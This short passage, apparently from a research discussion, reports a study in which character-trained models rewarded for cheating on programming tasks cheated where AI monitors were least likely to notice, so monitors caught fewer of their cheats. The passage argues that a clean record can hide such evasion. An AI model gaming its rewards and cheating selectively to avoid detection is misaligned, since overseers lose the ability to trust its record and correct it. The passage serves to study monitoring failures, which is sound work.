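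A developer who judges a model by its record may also be misled by what monitors miss. After Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded cheating, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's on one set of programming tasks. The character-trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. A model with few recorded offences may therefore be trustworthy, or it may have cheated where the monitor was least likely to detect it.
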